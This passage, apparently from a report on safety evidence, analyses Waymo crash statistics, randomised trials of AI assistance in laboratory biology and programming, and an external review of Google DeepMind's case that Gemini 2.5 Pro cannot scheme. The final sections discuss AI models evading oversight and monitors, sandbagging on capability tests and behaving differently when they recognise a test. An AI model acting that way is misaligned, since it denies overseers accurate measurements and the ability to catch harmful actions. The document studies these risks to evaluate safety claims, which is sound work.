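Software changes are a more serious problem. Waymo pools miles from all versions because separating them would leave too few crashes to compare. Mileage has grown so fast that recent versions dominate the total. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* reports 170.7 million miles through December 2025, so in the next six months the cars drove roughly 100 million of the 271.3 million total.

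A fault in a new version is slow to show up in a pooled crash rate. Suppose an update tripled the rate of serious crashes, from 3 to 9 per 271 million miles. The fleet would drive its first 10 million miles with the update in less than three weeks. Over that distance, the expected number of serious crashes would be 0.33, and there would be a 72% chance of none.

### Researchers who work for the company

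Waymo employees wrote most of the studies that compare its cars with human drivers. They chose the outcomes, the benchmarks and the corrections, and each choice could favour the company without anyone intending it. Waymo replies that its methods have passed peer review and that anyone can download the data and repeat the calculations. It also publishes release notes that record changes to the data and methods, so outsiders can check whether a change improved the results (Waymo, 2025).

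The IIHS study is better evidence on this point because other people made the choices, but it is not fully independent. Both analyses use Waymo's own crash reports and mileage, since no national rule requires companies to disclose how far their cars drive. An error in the mileage would affect both, but it would have to be very large to account for the lower injury crash rate. The 183 injury crashes would match the human benchmark only if the cars had driven about 49 million miles instead of 271 million.

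The lack of mileage data also limits the conclusion to one company. IIHS counted 50 reportable crashes for Cruise, a rival that has since shut down its driverless programme, but could not calculate a crash rate without Cruise's mileage.

### Why deaths need more miles

The rarer an event is, the more miles are needed to establish its rate, so deaths, the rarest outcome, need the most. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) covered only 6.1 million miles with trained operators on board, so it could compare minor collisions but not severe ones.

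If a fleet has a death rate of λ per mile, the chance of no deaths in n miles is e^(−λn). The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record is the one that makes this chance 5%:

e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = 2.996/n ≈ 3/n

This is the 95% upper bound on the death rate after n miles without a death. For the bound to match a human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, the fleet needs

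n = 3 / (1.09 / 100 million) ≈ 275 million miles

*Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* puts the American rate between about 1.1 and 1.4 deaths per 100 million miles since 2014. At 1.4, driverless cars would have to drive 214 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their rate is lower.

Waymo has driven almost 275 million miles, but it has not shown that its cars cause fewer deaths than human drivers. It says its mileage is still too low for a statistically meaningful comparison of deaths, so it does not publish a separate rate for them. Any fatal crashes it has classified would be among the three it lists as causing serious injury or death. If none of the three was fatal, the upper bound on Waymo's rate is about 1.1 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, roughly the national human death rate, and if one was fatal, the bound is about 1.7.

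The national rate is also a poor benchmark here because it includes freeways and country roads, and it counts people killed, not vehicles in fatal crashes. A proper comparison would use fatal crashes on the same city streets.

Driving 275 million miles without a death is also a hard test to pass. A fleet whose true death rate was 80% below the human rate would have only a 55% chance of passing. If the test instead allowed up to two deaths over 578 million miles, the fleet would have about an 87% chance of showing that its rate was lower than the human one. At the pace of early 2026, Waymo could reach that distance in about a year and a half. If the fleet's rate were only 20% below the human rate, it would need around 13 billion miles for an 80% chance of showing the improvement, which would take more than 60 years at the same pace.

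The evidence on injuries is much stronger. The difference between 183 crashes and the expected 1,024 is far too large to be chance, and even the three serious crashes are well below the expected 58. When experts told NBC Bay Area in 2024 that they wanted more data and more miles, Trent Victor of Waymo called such requests a way of "putting doubt into people's minds". The experts' request was reasonable, at least for deaths, and it is still reasonable now.

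### Better than which driver?

Some critics accept the figures but object to the human benchmark. Streetsblog USA calls it far too low, and Jacobs notes that the average includes drivers who are drunk, tired or distracted. A careful passenger might want to know whether a Waymo is safer than a sober, attentive driver.

Waymo answers that its comparison measures the effect on roads as they are now, and that nobody has reliable figures for how many miles sober drivers drive. It also says that no public data allow a comparison with taxi or ride-hailing drivers across a wide range of crashes. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) did compare driverless cars in San Francisco with Uber drivers, but it covered only about a million miles of Waymo's driverless driving.

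On the existing figures, a group of careful drivers would need an injury-crash rate 82% below the average to match Waymo's. If their rate were half the average, Waymo's would still be 64% lower. Careful drivers could therefore be much safer than average without being as safe as Waymo, but comparisons with the average driver do not show how safe careful drivers are.

CBT News notes that the IIHS results appeared amid a series of recalls and federal scrutiny of specific incidents. The National Transportation Safety Board is investigating a crash in which a Waymo hit a nine-year-old in a school zone, causing minor injuries. School zones make up only a small part of the cars' driving, so a low average crash rate does not refute a doubt about how they behave near schools. Refuting it requires evidence about their driving in those areas.

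IIHS president David Harkey accepts that the cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale" but thinks the current data collection system cannot monitor a large expansion. Teoh and colleagues say that reading every crash description by hand will become impractical as fleets grow.

### Crash data in a safety case

A regulator who has to approve a driverless car before it carries passengers cannot wait for hundreds of millions of miles. A safety case therefore needs evidence about the design and testing as well. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems*, the 2021 report, offers patterns for arguments about safety requirements, hazard analysis, components that use machine learning, monitors that watch those components, and changes to the system over time. A simplified case for a driverless taxi might look like this:

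```
The taxi is acceptably safe on this city's streets
 |-- The team has identified the hazards and set suitable requirements
 |-- The vehicle can cope with faults          (design analysis, fault tests)
 |-- The software drives acceptably            (simulation, track and road tests)
 |-- Staff can support it                      (remote assistance, maintenance)
 |-- Each update meets the same requirements   (tests before release)
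 |-- Results on the road agree with the rest   (crash rates)
```

Broadly, Waymo uses its safety case to decide whether a version of the software is safe enough to release, then uses crash rates after release to check whether that process worked. *Comparison of Waymo RO Crash Data to Human Benchmarks at 7.1M Miles* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2023) describes the rates as adding to confidence over time, alongside other methods.

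The other branches can address doubts that the crash rates leave open. To address the doubt about deaths, Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its software in their place. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the driver who had to respond. To address the doubt about average drivers, Waymo tests its software against a model of an unimpaired driver whose eyes are on the road. Both tests rely on the company's simulations, and replaying human crashes cannot reveal kinds of crash that only a computer would cause.

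A fault in an update also has to be found before release, since it could take months to appear in the crash rate. In an assurance case, the pooled figure of 82% would support the claim about past performance. The claim that next month's software is equally safe would need test results for that software. If the old crash rate were the only support offered, the claim would need an undercutting defeater attached.

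The same applies when the service moves to a new city. By the end of 2024, Waymo's cars had driven so little in Austin that IIHS could not tell whether they were better or worse than human drivers there. By June 2026, after 21 million miles, Waymo reported 84% fewer injury crashes in the city than the human benchmark. The people who decided to start the service there did not have this evidence.

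## Trials of AI assistance: what randomisation does not remove

Waymo's comparisons can correct for place and time of day because researchers have records of both. A randomised trial can also deal with confounders that nobody has recorded or thought of. Researchers choose at random who receives the treatment, so nothing about the participants can influence which group they join. If a coin toss had decided who smoked, Fisher's genotype would have been about as common among smokers as non-smokers.

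### How a coin toss deals with confounders

Let Y₁ be how well a person would do at some task with help, and Y₀ how well the same person would do without it. Researchers only ever see one of the two. If E stands for an average, the difference they observe between the groups is

E[Y₁ | help] − E[Y₀ | no help] = E[Y₁ − Y₀ | help] + (E[Y₀ | help] − E[Y₀ | no help])

The first term on the right is the effect of the help. The bracketed term is the confounding, which is the difference in how well the two groups would have done if nobody had received help. When people choose whether to get help, the keener ones may choose it, which makes the bracketed term positive. When a coin toss decides, both groups are random draws from the same people, so the term averages zero over many repetitions of the toss. This holds for every cause of performance, measured or not.

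In any single trial the bracket will not be exactly zero. If a share p of participants have some characteristic and each group has n people, the gap between the groups in that characteristic typically has a standard deviation of

√(2p(1 − p)/n)

Suppose the carmaker tosses a coin before each trial to decide which pedestrian detector to run, and half the trials take place at night. With 1,000 trials of each detector, the difference between their shares of night trials has a standard deviation of 2.2 percentage points. A difference of that size would shift the comparison of miss rates by about 0.2 points, whereas the original crew schedule shifted it by 7.6. With only ten trials of each detector, the standard deviation is 22 points.

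Randomisation turns confounding from a systematic error into a chance error. Chance error, unlike systematic error, shrinks as the trial grows, and the confidence interval allows for it.

### A laboratory trial with novices

AI developers worry that language models could help untrained people make biological weapons. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested part of this worry in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, using five laboratory tasks that stand in for such work but involve no dangerous pathogen. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates with little laboratory experience, worked alone over eight weeks in the summer of 2025.

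Of the 153 participants, 77 were randomly assigned to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 had the internet only. The main outcome was completing a core sequence of three tasks. Four participants with models completed it (5.2%), compared with five with the internet only (6.6%). The risk ratio was 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62).

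The groups were similar in most respects, but 12 people in the model group had a bachelor's degree as their highest qualification, compared with 3 in the internet group. Across dozens of recorded characteristics, chance will occasionally produce a gap that large. If a degree helps with laboratory work, the imbalance would have made the models look more useful than they were, so it cannot explain why no benefit appeared.

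After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in an unplanned statistical analysis. They estimated that access to models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with about an 86% probability of some benefit. Gains on single tasks can compound. A gain of 1.4 on each of three independent tasks would make completing all three 2.7 times as likely, but the same analysis gave an estimate of only 1.3 for the actual core sequence.

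### Why "no significant difference" does not mean "no increase in risk"

Statistical power is the chance that a trial will find a significant difference if a difference of a stated size really exists. For a comparison of two completion rates, p₀ without models and p₁ with them, the number of people needed in each group is roughly

n ≈ (1.645 + 1.282)² × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / (p₁ − p₀)²

Here 1.645 corresponds to the one-sided 5% test that the trial used, and 1.282 to 90% power. From pilot work, Hong and colleagues had expected completion rates of 18.8% and 40.4%, so about 75 people per group seemed enough. Experts and practised forecasters, asked separately, had predicted 12% and 27%, but all these figures were too high.

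| Rate without models | Rate with models | Needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 18.8% | 40.4% (as planned) | 72 |
| 6.6% | 19.8% (three times) | 108 |
| 6.6% | 13.2% (twice) | about 350 |
| 6.6% | 9.2% (1.4 times) | about 1,800 |

The internet group's completion rate was 6.6%, and at that rate the trial was much too small to detect a doubling. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had 36% power to detect an odds ratio of 2, which would mean a rise to about 12.4%. It would have missed an increase of that size almost two times in three.

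The nine people who finished provide a little evidence against a large effect. The groups were almost equal in size, so if models make no difference, each finisher was about equally likely to come from either group, and the chance that exactly four of the nine would come from the model group is 25%. If models double the completion rate, each finisher had about a two-thirds chance of coming from the model group, and the chance of exactly four falls to 10%. The likelihood ratio is therefore 2.4, so someone who initially thought the two possibilities equally likely should become 71% confident that models make no difference. For a 1.4-fold increase, the ratio is only about 1.3, so the result barely helps distinguish an increase of that size from no effect.

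The abstract states that the models "did not substantially increase novice completion of complex laboratory procedures". That describes what happened to these participants, but it is too strong as a claim about what models can do, because the interval includa 2.6-fold increase and Hong and colleagues call the trial underpowered. In an assurance case, the small number of finishers would be an undercutting defeater, because the trial could easily have produced the same counts even if the models did increase the risk.

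### The other doubts about the laboratory trial

Because only nine participants finished, Hong and colleagues also measured how far everyone progressed. The model group was ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps, which suggests some benefit, though the steps are not independent. They compared everyone assigned to each group, including people who never started a task. Comparing only those who reached a late step would have broken the randomisation, because models may have helped weaker participants get that far.

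The participants may have used the models badly. All had four hours of training before the random assignment, but use varied widely, and 40% of the model group never uploaded an image for a model to examine. On the one task with enough successes to analyse, heavier users did not do significantly better. But this comparison is not randomised, and people who are struggling may ask more questions, which would hide a benefit.

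The models were also part of the problem. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' transcripts and found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice. They also report that advice became more accurate between the mid-2025 models and those of 2026. This makes the age of the models a more serious doubt, because a newer model might have given correct advice in cases where better prompting might have done little to help.

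Participants in the internet group could have used AI secretly, which would make the groups look more alike. Firewalls blocked the known AI tools, and in a survey 65 of the 76 participants said they had never used one. Four admitted using one, two of them only once, and seven did not answer. Only five people in the group finished, so a few rule-breakers could affect the results, but excluding the four who admitted using AI did not change any conclusion.

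Twenty-five people dropped out or missed too many sessions, 12 from the internet group and 13 from the model group. The similar numbers are reassuring, but the people who left one group may still have differed from those who left the other. On the task where models seemed to help most, 69% of the model group succeeded against 55% of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance (P = 0.059). Among people with good attendance, the rates were 80% and 62%, a significant difference (P = 0.025). But the people who kept attending in each group are no longer a random half of the original participants, so the second difference could partly reflect who stayed as well as the effect of the models.

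Participants could not be blinded to their group, so those without access to models might have given up sooner or worked harder to compensate. Daily surveys found similar effort and frustration in both groups, which is some evidence against a large effect of this kind. Couriers collected samples under coded names and mixed those from the two groups, so assessors did not know who had produced them. This largely refutes the suspicion that assessors favoured one group.

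Finally, even a flawless trial would measure effects only for the people and models in it. The participants in this trial were paid volunteers who worked four hours a day in a laboratory that others had equipped. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case.

### Software developers who did not want to work without AI

A trial can also randomise tasks instead of people. Researchers at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, ran such a trial in early 2025 and reported it in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). They recruited 16 programmers who had worked on the software projects in question for an average of five years. The programmers listed real tasks they wanted to do and forecast how long each would take. A simulated coin toss then decided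 whether they could use AI on each task. They completed 246 tasks and were paid $150 an hour.

Each programmer worked both with and without AI, so differences in skill between programmers could not systematically favour either condition. Before starting, the programmers predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they thought it had done so by 20%. However, tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39%.

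The raw difference was 34%. By chance, the tasks with AI were somewhat harder, with an average forecast of 116 minutes without AI, compared with 106 for the others. Becker and colleagues corrected for this with the equation

log(time) = α + β × (1 if AI allowed, otherwise 0) + δ × log(forecast time without AI) + error

The effect of AI is e^β − 1, which came to 19%. Correcting for the programmers' forecasts is safe because they made them before the coin toss, so being allowed to use AI could not have affected the forecasts. Adjusting for a later outcome, such as the amount of code written, could have removed part of the effect under study.

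Becker and colleagues also looked for cheating and unfinished work. They found AI use in 3 of 54 screen recordings of tasks where it was forbidden. Programmers failed to complete 13 tasks they had committed to, 7 without AI and 6 with it, and those who completed everything were still 21% slower with AI. They could not rule out that heavy users of AI had declined to take part.

This had become a serious problem by the next study. In August 2025, METR (2026) began a larger follow-up with newer tools. The 57 programmers, ten of them from the first trial, worked on more than 800 tasks and were paid $50 an hour.

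| Programmers | Change in time when AI was allowed | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Follow-up: returning | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Follow-up: new | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The follow-up suggests that AI had begun to save time, but METR considers the results unreliable. More programmers refused to join because they did not want to do half their work without AI, and the lower pay probably contributed. Among those who did join, 30% to 50% said they were holding back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One reported avoiding tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

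### Selection before and after the coin toss

If programmers hold tasks back before randomisation, the comparison is still fair, but it measures the effect of AI only on the tasks they submit. Suppose a programmer has ten tasks that would each take 10 hours without AI. AI saves half an hour on each of six tasks and 6 hours on each of the other four, which cuts the total time by 27%, from 100 hours to 73. If the programmer submits only the first six, a perfectly run trial will correctly find a saving of 5% on those six.

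Selectively dropping tasks after randomisation biases the comparison. Some programmers in the follow-up were less likely to finish a task if they could not use AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Suppose AI has no effect, and each condition contains five tasks that take 2 hours and five that take 10, so the average is 6 hours in both. If a programmer without AI abandons three of the long tasks, the average for the completed ones falls to 4.3 hours, and AI appears to make work take 40% longer.

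Both kinds of selection would make AI look less useful than it is, so METR thinks its estimates are probably lower bounds. It calls them only very weak evidence of how much the benefit has grown. Some programmers also ran several AI agents at once and worked on something else while they waited, which made it hard to tell how long each task had taken.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, a reanalysis that adjusts for the mix of tasks and programmers, estimates a speedup of 20%. It deliberately uses assumptions that favour high speedups, so the estimate shows how much selection might matter and is not a best guess. Reweighting cannot estimate the savings on types of task that nobody submitted. Asking the programmers is a poor substitute, because those in the first trial believed AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

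METR is considering several new designs. Giving everyone fixed tasks would stop participants from choosing convenient ones, but those tasks would be less like real work. Assigning each programmer to use AI for all tasks or none would also reduce selection among tasks, but it would have less statistical power and deter even more of the people who dislike working without AI. Shorter trials with better pay might persuade more people to join and follow the rules, though each task would cost more.

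### Which remedy answers which doubt

Analysing people by assigned group means counting them in the group they were randomly assigned to, even if they drop out or break the rules. This refutes the objection that the researchers made the groups differ by removing people. It works well when every participant has an outcome, as in the laboratory trial, where someone who left early had not finished. It cannot correct for abandoned tasks in METR's follow-up, because those tasks have no completion time.

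Poor adherence also makes effects look smaller. If models double completion from 6% to 12% for people who use them properly, but half the group barely does, the group's rate will be only 9%. Researchers who claim that a treatment works can accept this dilution because it counts against their claim. But it favours a claim that AI adds no risk, so researchers making that claim should also report results for participants who followed the protocol. Hong and colleagues did, and the risk ratio for the core sequence was 0.80, almost the same as before.

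Pre-registration means publishing the planned outcomes and analysis before seeing the results. It guards against researchers trying many analyses and reporting the one they liked. Hong and colleagues registered their main outcome before the trial began and a detailed analysis plan later, before anyone analysing the data knew who was in which group. Their changes included cutting the threshold for success on one task to a fifth of its original level. They made this change before the groups were revealed, so they could not have chosen it to favour either side. The pooled estimate of 1.4 lacks this protection, although three alternative analyses gave broadly similar results.

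To address the doubt that a null result only reflects a small trial, researchers can set a margin in advance. The margin is the largest increase they would regard as unimportant, and they check whether the whole confidence interval lies below it. The laboratory trial was designed to detect a benefit and had no such margin. Its interval for the difference in completion rates ran from −9.9 to +6.9 percentage points, so it would have passed with a margin of 10 points and failed with a margin of 5. However, a 10-point margin would mean treating a rise from 6.6% to 16.6% as unimportant. Showing an increase of less than 5 points would take about 420 people per group, if models truly have no effect and 6.6% of people finish without them. Choosing the margin after seeing the interval would defeat its purpose, and even a margin chosen in advance needs a reason based on how much harm the extra successes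 could do.

Repetition with newer models is the only one of the four that can address the doubt about superseded models, but each repetition will also go out of date. Two new models came out while the eight-week laboratory trial was still running, and the results appeared six months after it ended. Checking new models' advice against expert answers is much faster, but it does not show whether a novice could follow that advice.

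| Remedy | Defeater it can refute | Doubt it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Analysis by assigned group | Removing drop-outs or rule-breakers made the groups unlike | Poor use of the tool, or secret use by the other group, hid an effect |
| Pre-registration | The researchers chose the analysis to suit the result | The planned trial was too small |
| Margin fixed in advance | The trial found nothing only because it was too small | The margin allows too much harm |
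| Repetition with newer models | The result applies only to superseded models | Later models may help more |

None of the four accounts for people who refuse to join or tasks that participants withhold. Participants also cannot be blinded, because they will always know whether they have an AI to ask. Anyone who relies on such a trial in an assurance case should therefore state which participants, tasks and models it covered, and reassess the claim when a newer model is released.

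## Google DeepMind's inability case: test results with several explanations

The novices in the laboratory trial wanted to succeed, so their failures were some evidence of what they could do. An AI model may fail a safety test because it lacks some unrelated skill or because it is not trying. Both doubts apply to a safety case that Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in May 2025. They argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro, then the company's most capable language model, could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend.

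This is an inability case because it relies on what the model cannot do and makes no claim about the model's intentions. Six outside reviewers examined it for three months. Their report, *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026), concludes that the test results moderately support some narrow claims but only weakly support the broad claims that the case's conclusion depends on.

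### Two abilities

The case is about what a model used inside the company could do if it were misaligned, meaning that its goals differed from those its developers intended.

```
The deployed model could not cause severe harm, even if misaligned
 |-- To cause severe harm, it would need BOTH of these:
 |     |-- stealth at the level of the most skilled humans
 |     |-- basic situational awareness
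 |-- It lacks AT LEAST ONE of them:
       |-- it lacks that level of stealth         (5 tests)
       |-- it lacks basic situational awareness   (11 tests)
```

Stealth is the ability to get around ordinary oversight. Situational awareness is the ability to work out and use relevant facts about the setting the model is running in. In its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), Google DeepMind names sabotage of code, research and decisions as the harms it has in mind.

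If H is severe harm, S is stealth and A is awareness, the argument runs:

H ⇒ (S and A); not S or not A; therefore not H

The logic is valid, so any doubt must concern one of the two premises. Phuong and colleagues supported the first by analogy with human employees. They reasoned that oversight has stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging a company, so an AI under similar oversight would need comparable skill. For awareness, they cited expert consensus.

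The reviewers want the case to show that the model lacks both abilities, rather than at least one. A model with only one might still do harm, they argue, because its surroundings could supply the information it lacks, or because people might go along with a plan it made no attempt to hide. The stronger claim is harder to support. If each claim of inability has a 20% chance of being wrong, and the two are independent, the claim that the model lacks at least one ability has a 4% chance of being wrong, while the claim that it lacks both has a 36% chance.

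### The results for Gemini 2.5 Pro

The tests are proxies for the behaviour that would matter in real use. The model had 50 attempts at each task. It never succeeded on eight of the eleven awareness tasks, and its best result on the other three was 42%, on a task that required changing a configuration setting. It seldom succeeded on three of the five stealth tasks, but succeeded about 44% and 35% of the time on the other two, which was similar to human performance.

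The formula used earlier for deaths in driverless cars gives a 95% upper bound of about 6% on the success rate after 50 attempts with no successes. That is low for a single attempt, but a model in daily use may get thousands of opportunities. A model with a true success rate of 1% would have a 61% chance of failing all 50 test attempts, and would then succeed about ten times in the next thousand. Failed attempts would also give overseers more chances to notice, so the amount of harm would not depend only on the number of opportunities.

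The stealth claim also depends on how well people do, and Phuong and colleagues had very few human results. They wrote that their baselines "should be taken with a pinch of salt". Suppose, with invented figures, that ten people tried a task and four succeeded. The true human success rate could be from about 12% to 74%, so a model that scored 44% might be well above or well below it.

The model matched people on two tasks. This does not show that it is as stealthy as the most skilled humans, because matching the people who happened to take a test is easier, but it does mean that those two tasks are not evidence that the model falls short.

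### The defeaters that the developers listed

Phuong and colleagues published their own doubts alongside the case. The review lists 20 defeaters in the argument, and ten of them were already in the original paper. Five concern the assumption that oversight would force a misaligned model to be very stealthy:

- The model might have some other superhuman ability, such as writing code that people cannot follow, and so need less stealth.
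- It might act faster than people can respond.
- It might have more opportunities to cause harm than a person has.
- People might check its work less carefully than a colleague's, especially if there is a great deal of it.
- Commercial pressure might lead a developer to weaken oversight.

The other five concern the tests. The tasks in either branch may be too hard or too specific, so failing them is weak evidence about real sabotage. The results in either branch may be too low because testers did not bring out the model's full ability, or because the model held back. The last is the shortage of human results.

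Most of these are undercutting defeaters, since the scores could be right and still not support the conclusion. Phuong and colleagues thought the case would still hold for the near future, by which they meant the model's immediate successors over about four months. They did not estimate how likely each doubt was to be correct or explain why the remaining risk was acceptable. The top claim therefore remains unsupported under Assurance 2.0, the method the reviewers used.

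### Four person-months of review

Each reviewer worked about one day a week for three months, or roughly four person-months combined. They first read the case separately and wrote down their doubts, so that nobody's first impression would influence the others. Then they checked the case's scope and logic, modelled the system it was about, looked for routes to harm, weighed the evidence and wrote counter-cases. They had already found many of the problems they later set out in detail during the first reading.

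They had to fill several gaps in the original paper. It did not define severe harm, so they defined it as losses above $1 billion, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties in a single incident. It also did not specify whether "internal deployment" covered Google DeepMind alone or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and products that billions of people use.

The top claim in the diagram, that the model could not cause severe harm at all, was broader than the argument beneath it. The paper's text is about harm through scheming and describes the model as "almost certainly incapable" of it. The reviewers understood the broader claim to be deliberate, on the assumption that oversight would prevent severe harm of any kind.

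To test that assumption, they looked for people who had caused severe harm despite ordinary oversight. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost over $460 million after it released faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes.

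The first example is a rebutting defeater for the claim that people under default oversight cannot cause severe harm. The second falls below the reviewers' $1 billion threshold. Both were accidents, so the people who caused them had nothing to hide beforehand. But they show that a single approved change can do enormous damage, which weakens the argument that a misaligned model would have to be exceptionally stealthy.

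### Other reasons to fail a test

The reviewers weighed the results for each claim as they would for a likelihood ratio, but gave their ratings in words because they thought any numbers would be too subjective.

| Claim | Support from the evidence |
|---|---|
| The stealth tasks reflect the stealth that real scheming needs | Moderate |
| The model does worse on them than people | Moderate |
| The model lacks top human-level stealth | Weak |
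| A model that fails the awareness tasks lacks basic awareness | Weak |
| The model fails the awareness tasks | Moderate |
| The model lacks sufficient awareness | Weak |

The ratings are lower for claims that are further removed from the scores. One reason is that each task requires several skills. To pass an awareness task, a model has to identify a fact about its situation, but it also has to use its tools competently and keep working until the task is done.

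In an invented example, the chance of success is the product of three probabilities, one for each skill. Suppose a model always notices the relevant fact, but uses its tools well enough and persists long enough each only 30% of the time. It succeeds on 9% of attempts and fails on 91%. A model that never notices the fact fails every time. The likelihood ratio for a single failure is 1/0.91, or about 1.1, so it barely helps distinguish the models. If tool use and persistence were each 95% reliable, the ratio would be about 10.

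A control could separate these explanations. The testers could tell the model the fact it was supposed to discover and run the task again. If it then succeeded, the earlier failure would be better evidence of poor awareness. If it still failed, the task was probably measuring something else.

The stealth tasks have the same problem to different degrees. The reviewers consider covering up an action and getting past a monitor the two most informative tasks, because a very stealthy model should do well on both. A third task requires a long strategy, so a model could fail it through poor planning. The two tasks on which Gemini matched people depend partly on persuasion, speed or the weakness of the oversight, and the reviewers treat them as weak evidence against the claim.

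### Eleven tests that count as about three

In nine of the eleven awareness tasks, the model must notice that it cannot finish its work without changing a setting. The other two concern a broken tool and information in logs. The reviewers conclude that the eleven tasks amount to about three distinct tests.

This makes a large difference when the results are combined. Suppose a model that lacks awareness is twice as likely to fail a test as a model that has it. Eleven independent failures would give a likelihood ratio of 2¹¹, or 2,048, and would raise someone's confidence that the model lacks awareness from 50% to 99.95%. Three would give a ratio of 2³, or 8, and would raise it to 89%. Repeating each task 50 times does not help, for the same reason that extra readings from one volunteer were a poor substitute for more volunteers in the oximeter trials.

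Gemini changed a setting to complete its work in 21 of 50 attempts (42%) on one task, so it did not lack the ability altogether. Its failures on similar tasks must partly reflect how those tasks differ, perhaps in difficulty or in how obvious the obstacle was. The tasks are therefore a little less interchangeable than the reviewers suggest, and the failures are harder to read as a general lack of awareness.

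Google DeepMind's description of situational awareness includes knowing facts about language models and their deployment, using those facts, and seeking new information. The tasks mostly cover using the facts. They also take place in a single session, so they would not detect awareness that builds up over many conversations.

### A model without its surroundings

The reviewers modeled a deployed AI system as eleven components. Besides the language model, these include the software that directs it, its memory, its tools, its permissions, the monitors, and the people who assign and check its work. The reviewers say the tests covered only the language model.

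That is slightly unfair, because the testers ran Gemini as an agent and gave it software to help it reason and plan. But the tests did not reproduce the memory, permissions or staff of a real workplace. A system that remembers earlier sessions may have more information about its situation than the same model has in a short test, while monitors and restricted permissions may make it less dangerous. These differences undercut the inference from the scores to the deployed system, but they don't show whether that system is more or less dangerous than the scores suggest.

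The stealth and awareness tests used a March 2025 preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the company applied its conclusion to versions released up to 17 June.

### A model that holds back

AI researchers call deliberate underperformance on a test "sandbagging". Unlike the confounders in the earlier cases, it changes the measurement itself. A patient's X-ray is the same whether or not someone is testing the classifier, but a language model's answers may depend on what it infers about a question's purpose.

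Let c be the chance that a model succeeds when it tries, and s the share of attempts on which it tries. The success rate that testers see is

observed rate = c × s

Fifty failures put an upper bound of 6% on the product, not on c. If the model tried on only one attempt in ten, its true ability could be as high as 60%.

The chance that a model holds back also sharply lowers the likelihood ratio. Suppose a model with the dangerous ability succeeds 90% of the time when it tries, while a model without it always fails. If both always try, a failure has a likelihood ratio of 1/0.1, or 10, in favor of inability. If there is an even chance that a capable model will hold back, it fails with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55, and the ratio drops to 1.8. If a capable model always held back, the ratio would be 1, and the test could not distinguish between the two models.

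This doubt is a particular problem for an inability case, which is supposed to hold even if the model is misaligned and so cannot assume that the model cooperates with the testers. The reviewers add that a model needs some awareness of its situation to hold back strategically, so the doubt is greatest for the models that the awareness tests are meant to detect.

Sandbagging could also affect both branches at once. With a 20% chance of error in each claim of inability, the chance that both were wrong was 4%. Add a 10% chance that the model held back throughout, and suppose that both claims are then wrong. The total becomes

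0.10 + 0.90 × 0.04 = 13.6%

Having two branches gives little protection against an error that they share.

The reviewers found no technique in the case for detecting sandbagging and no calculation of how much sandbagging there could be without changing the conclusion. The testers' planning software would help a model that was trying to do well, but it wouldn't stop a model from deliberately underperforming. The reviewers suggest also trying to draw out hidden ability and examining the model's internal workings. Either could reveal that a model had been holding back, but finding nothing would be weaker evidence that it hadn't, because the method might have missed the sandbagging.

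Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores come with no figure for how often it held back. The two moderately high stealth results make it unlikely that the model failed every test on purpose, but it could still have deliberately underperformed on some of the others.

### A model that recognises a test

A model can recognise that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Even if it isn't trying to fail, it may behave differently, as drivers do when they see a police car.

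The online post *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* is about what Gemini models tend to do rather than what they are able to do. In the discussion under the post, one reader asked whether recognising a test made the models safer or less safe on balance, and the question was left open. Another commenter noted that a model may be unsure how real its surroundings are and what is at stake, and so may misjudge how much an unstated constraint matters.

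If recognition does change behaviour, an overall rate of misbehaviour in tests can be a poor guide to real use. In an invented example, a model misbehaves in 3% of test scenarios and recognises 60% of them as tests. If it misbehaves in 1% of those, its rate in the remaining 40% must be

(3% − 0.6 × 1%) / 0.4 = 6%

The rate in real use could be double the published one. If recognition made the model behave worse, the published rate would be too high.

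This correction also has a confounder. The scenarios that a model recognises as tests are probably cruder or more extreme than those it takes to be real, which could affect its behaviour directly. A better test would compare the same scenario with and without the clues that reveal the test, changing nothing else, as DeGrave and colleagues changed only the markers on their X-rays. Unchanged behaviour would rule out a large effect of those clues, but the testers might have missed other clues, or the model might have recognised the test without saying so.

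Gemini 3.1 showed more reasoning about scheming than versions 3.0 and 2.5 did. The same reader asked whether this was because more capable models are better at spotting opportunities to scheme, because 3.1 was less well aligned, or because it was more likely to play along with fiction. Each explanation would account for the increase but call for a different response from the developer.

### The three counter-cases

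The reviewers grouped their objections into three counter-cases. A counter-case is structured like an assurance case, but it argues that the original case does not justify its conclusion. It does not have to show that the system is dangerous. It works like a large defeater, and the developers can answer its claims and evidence point by point.

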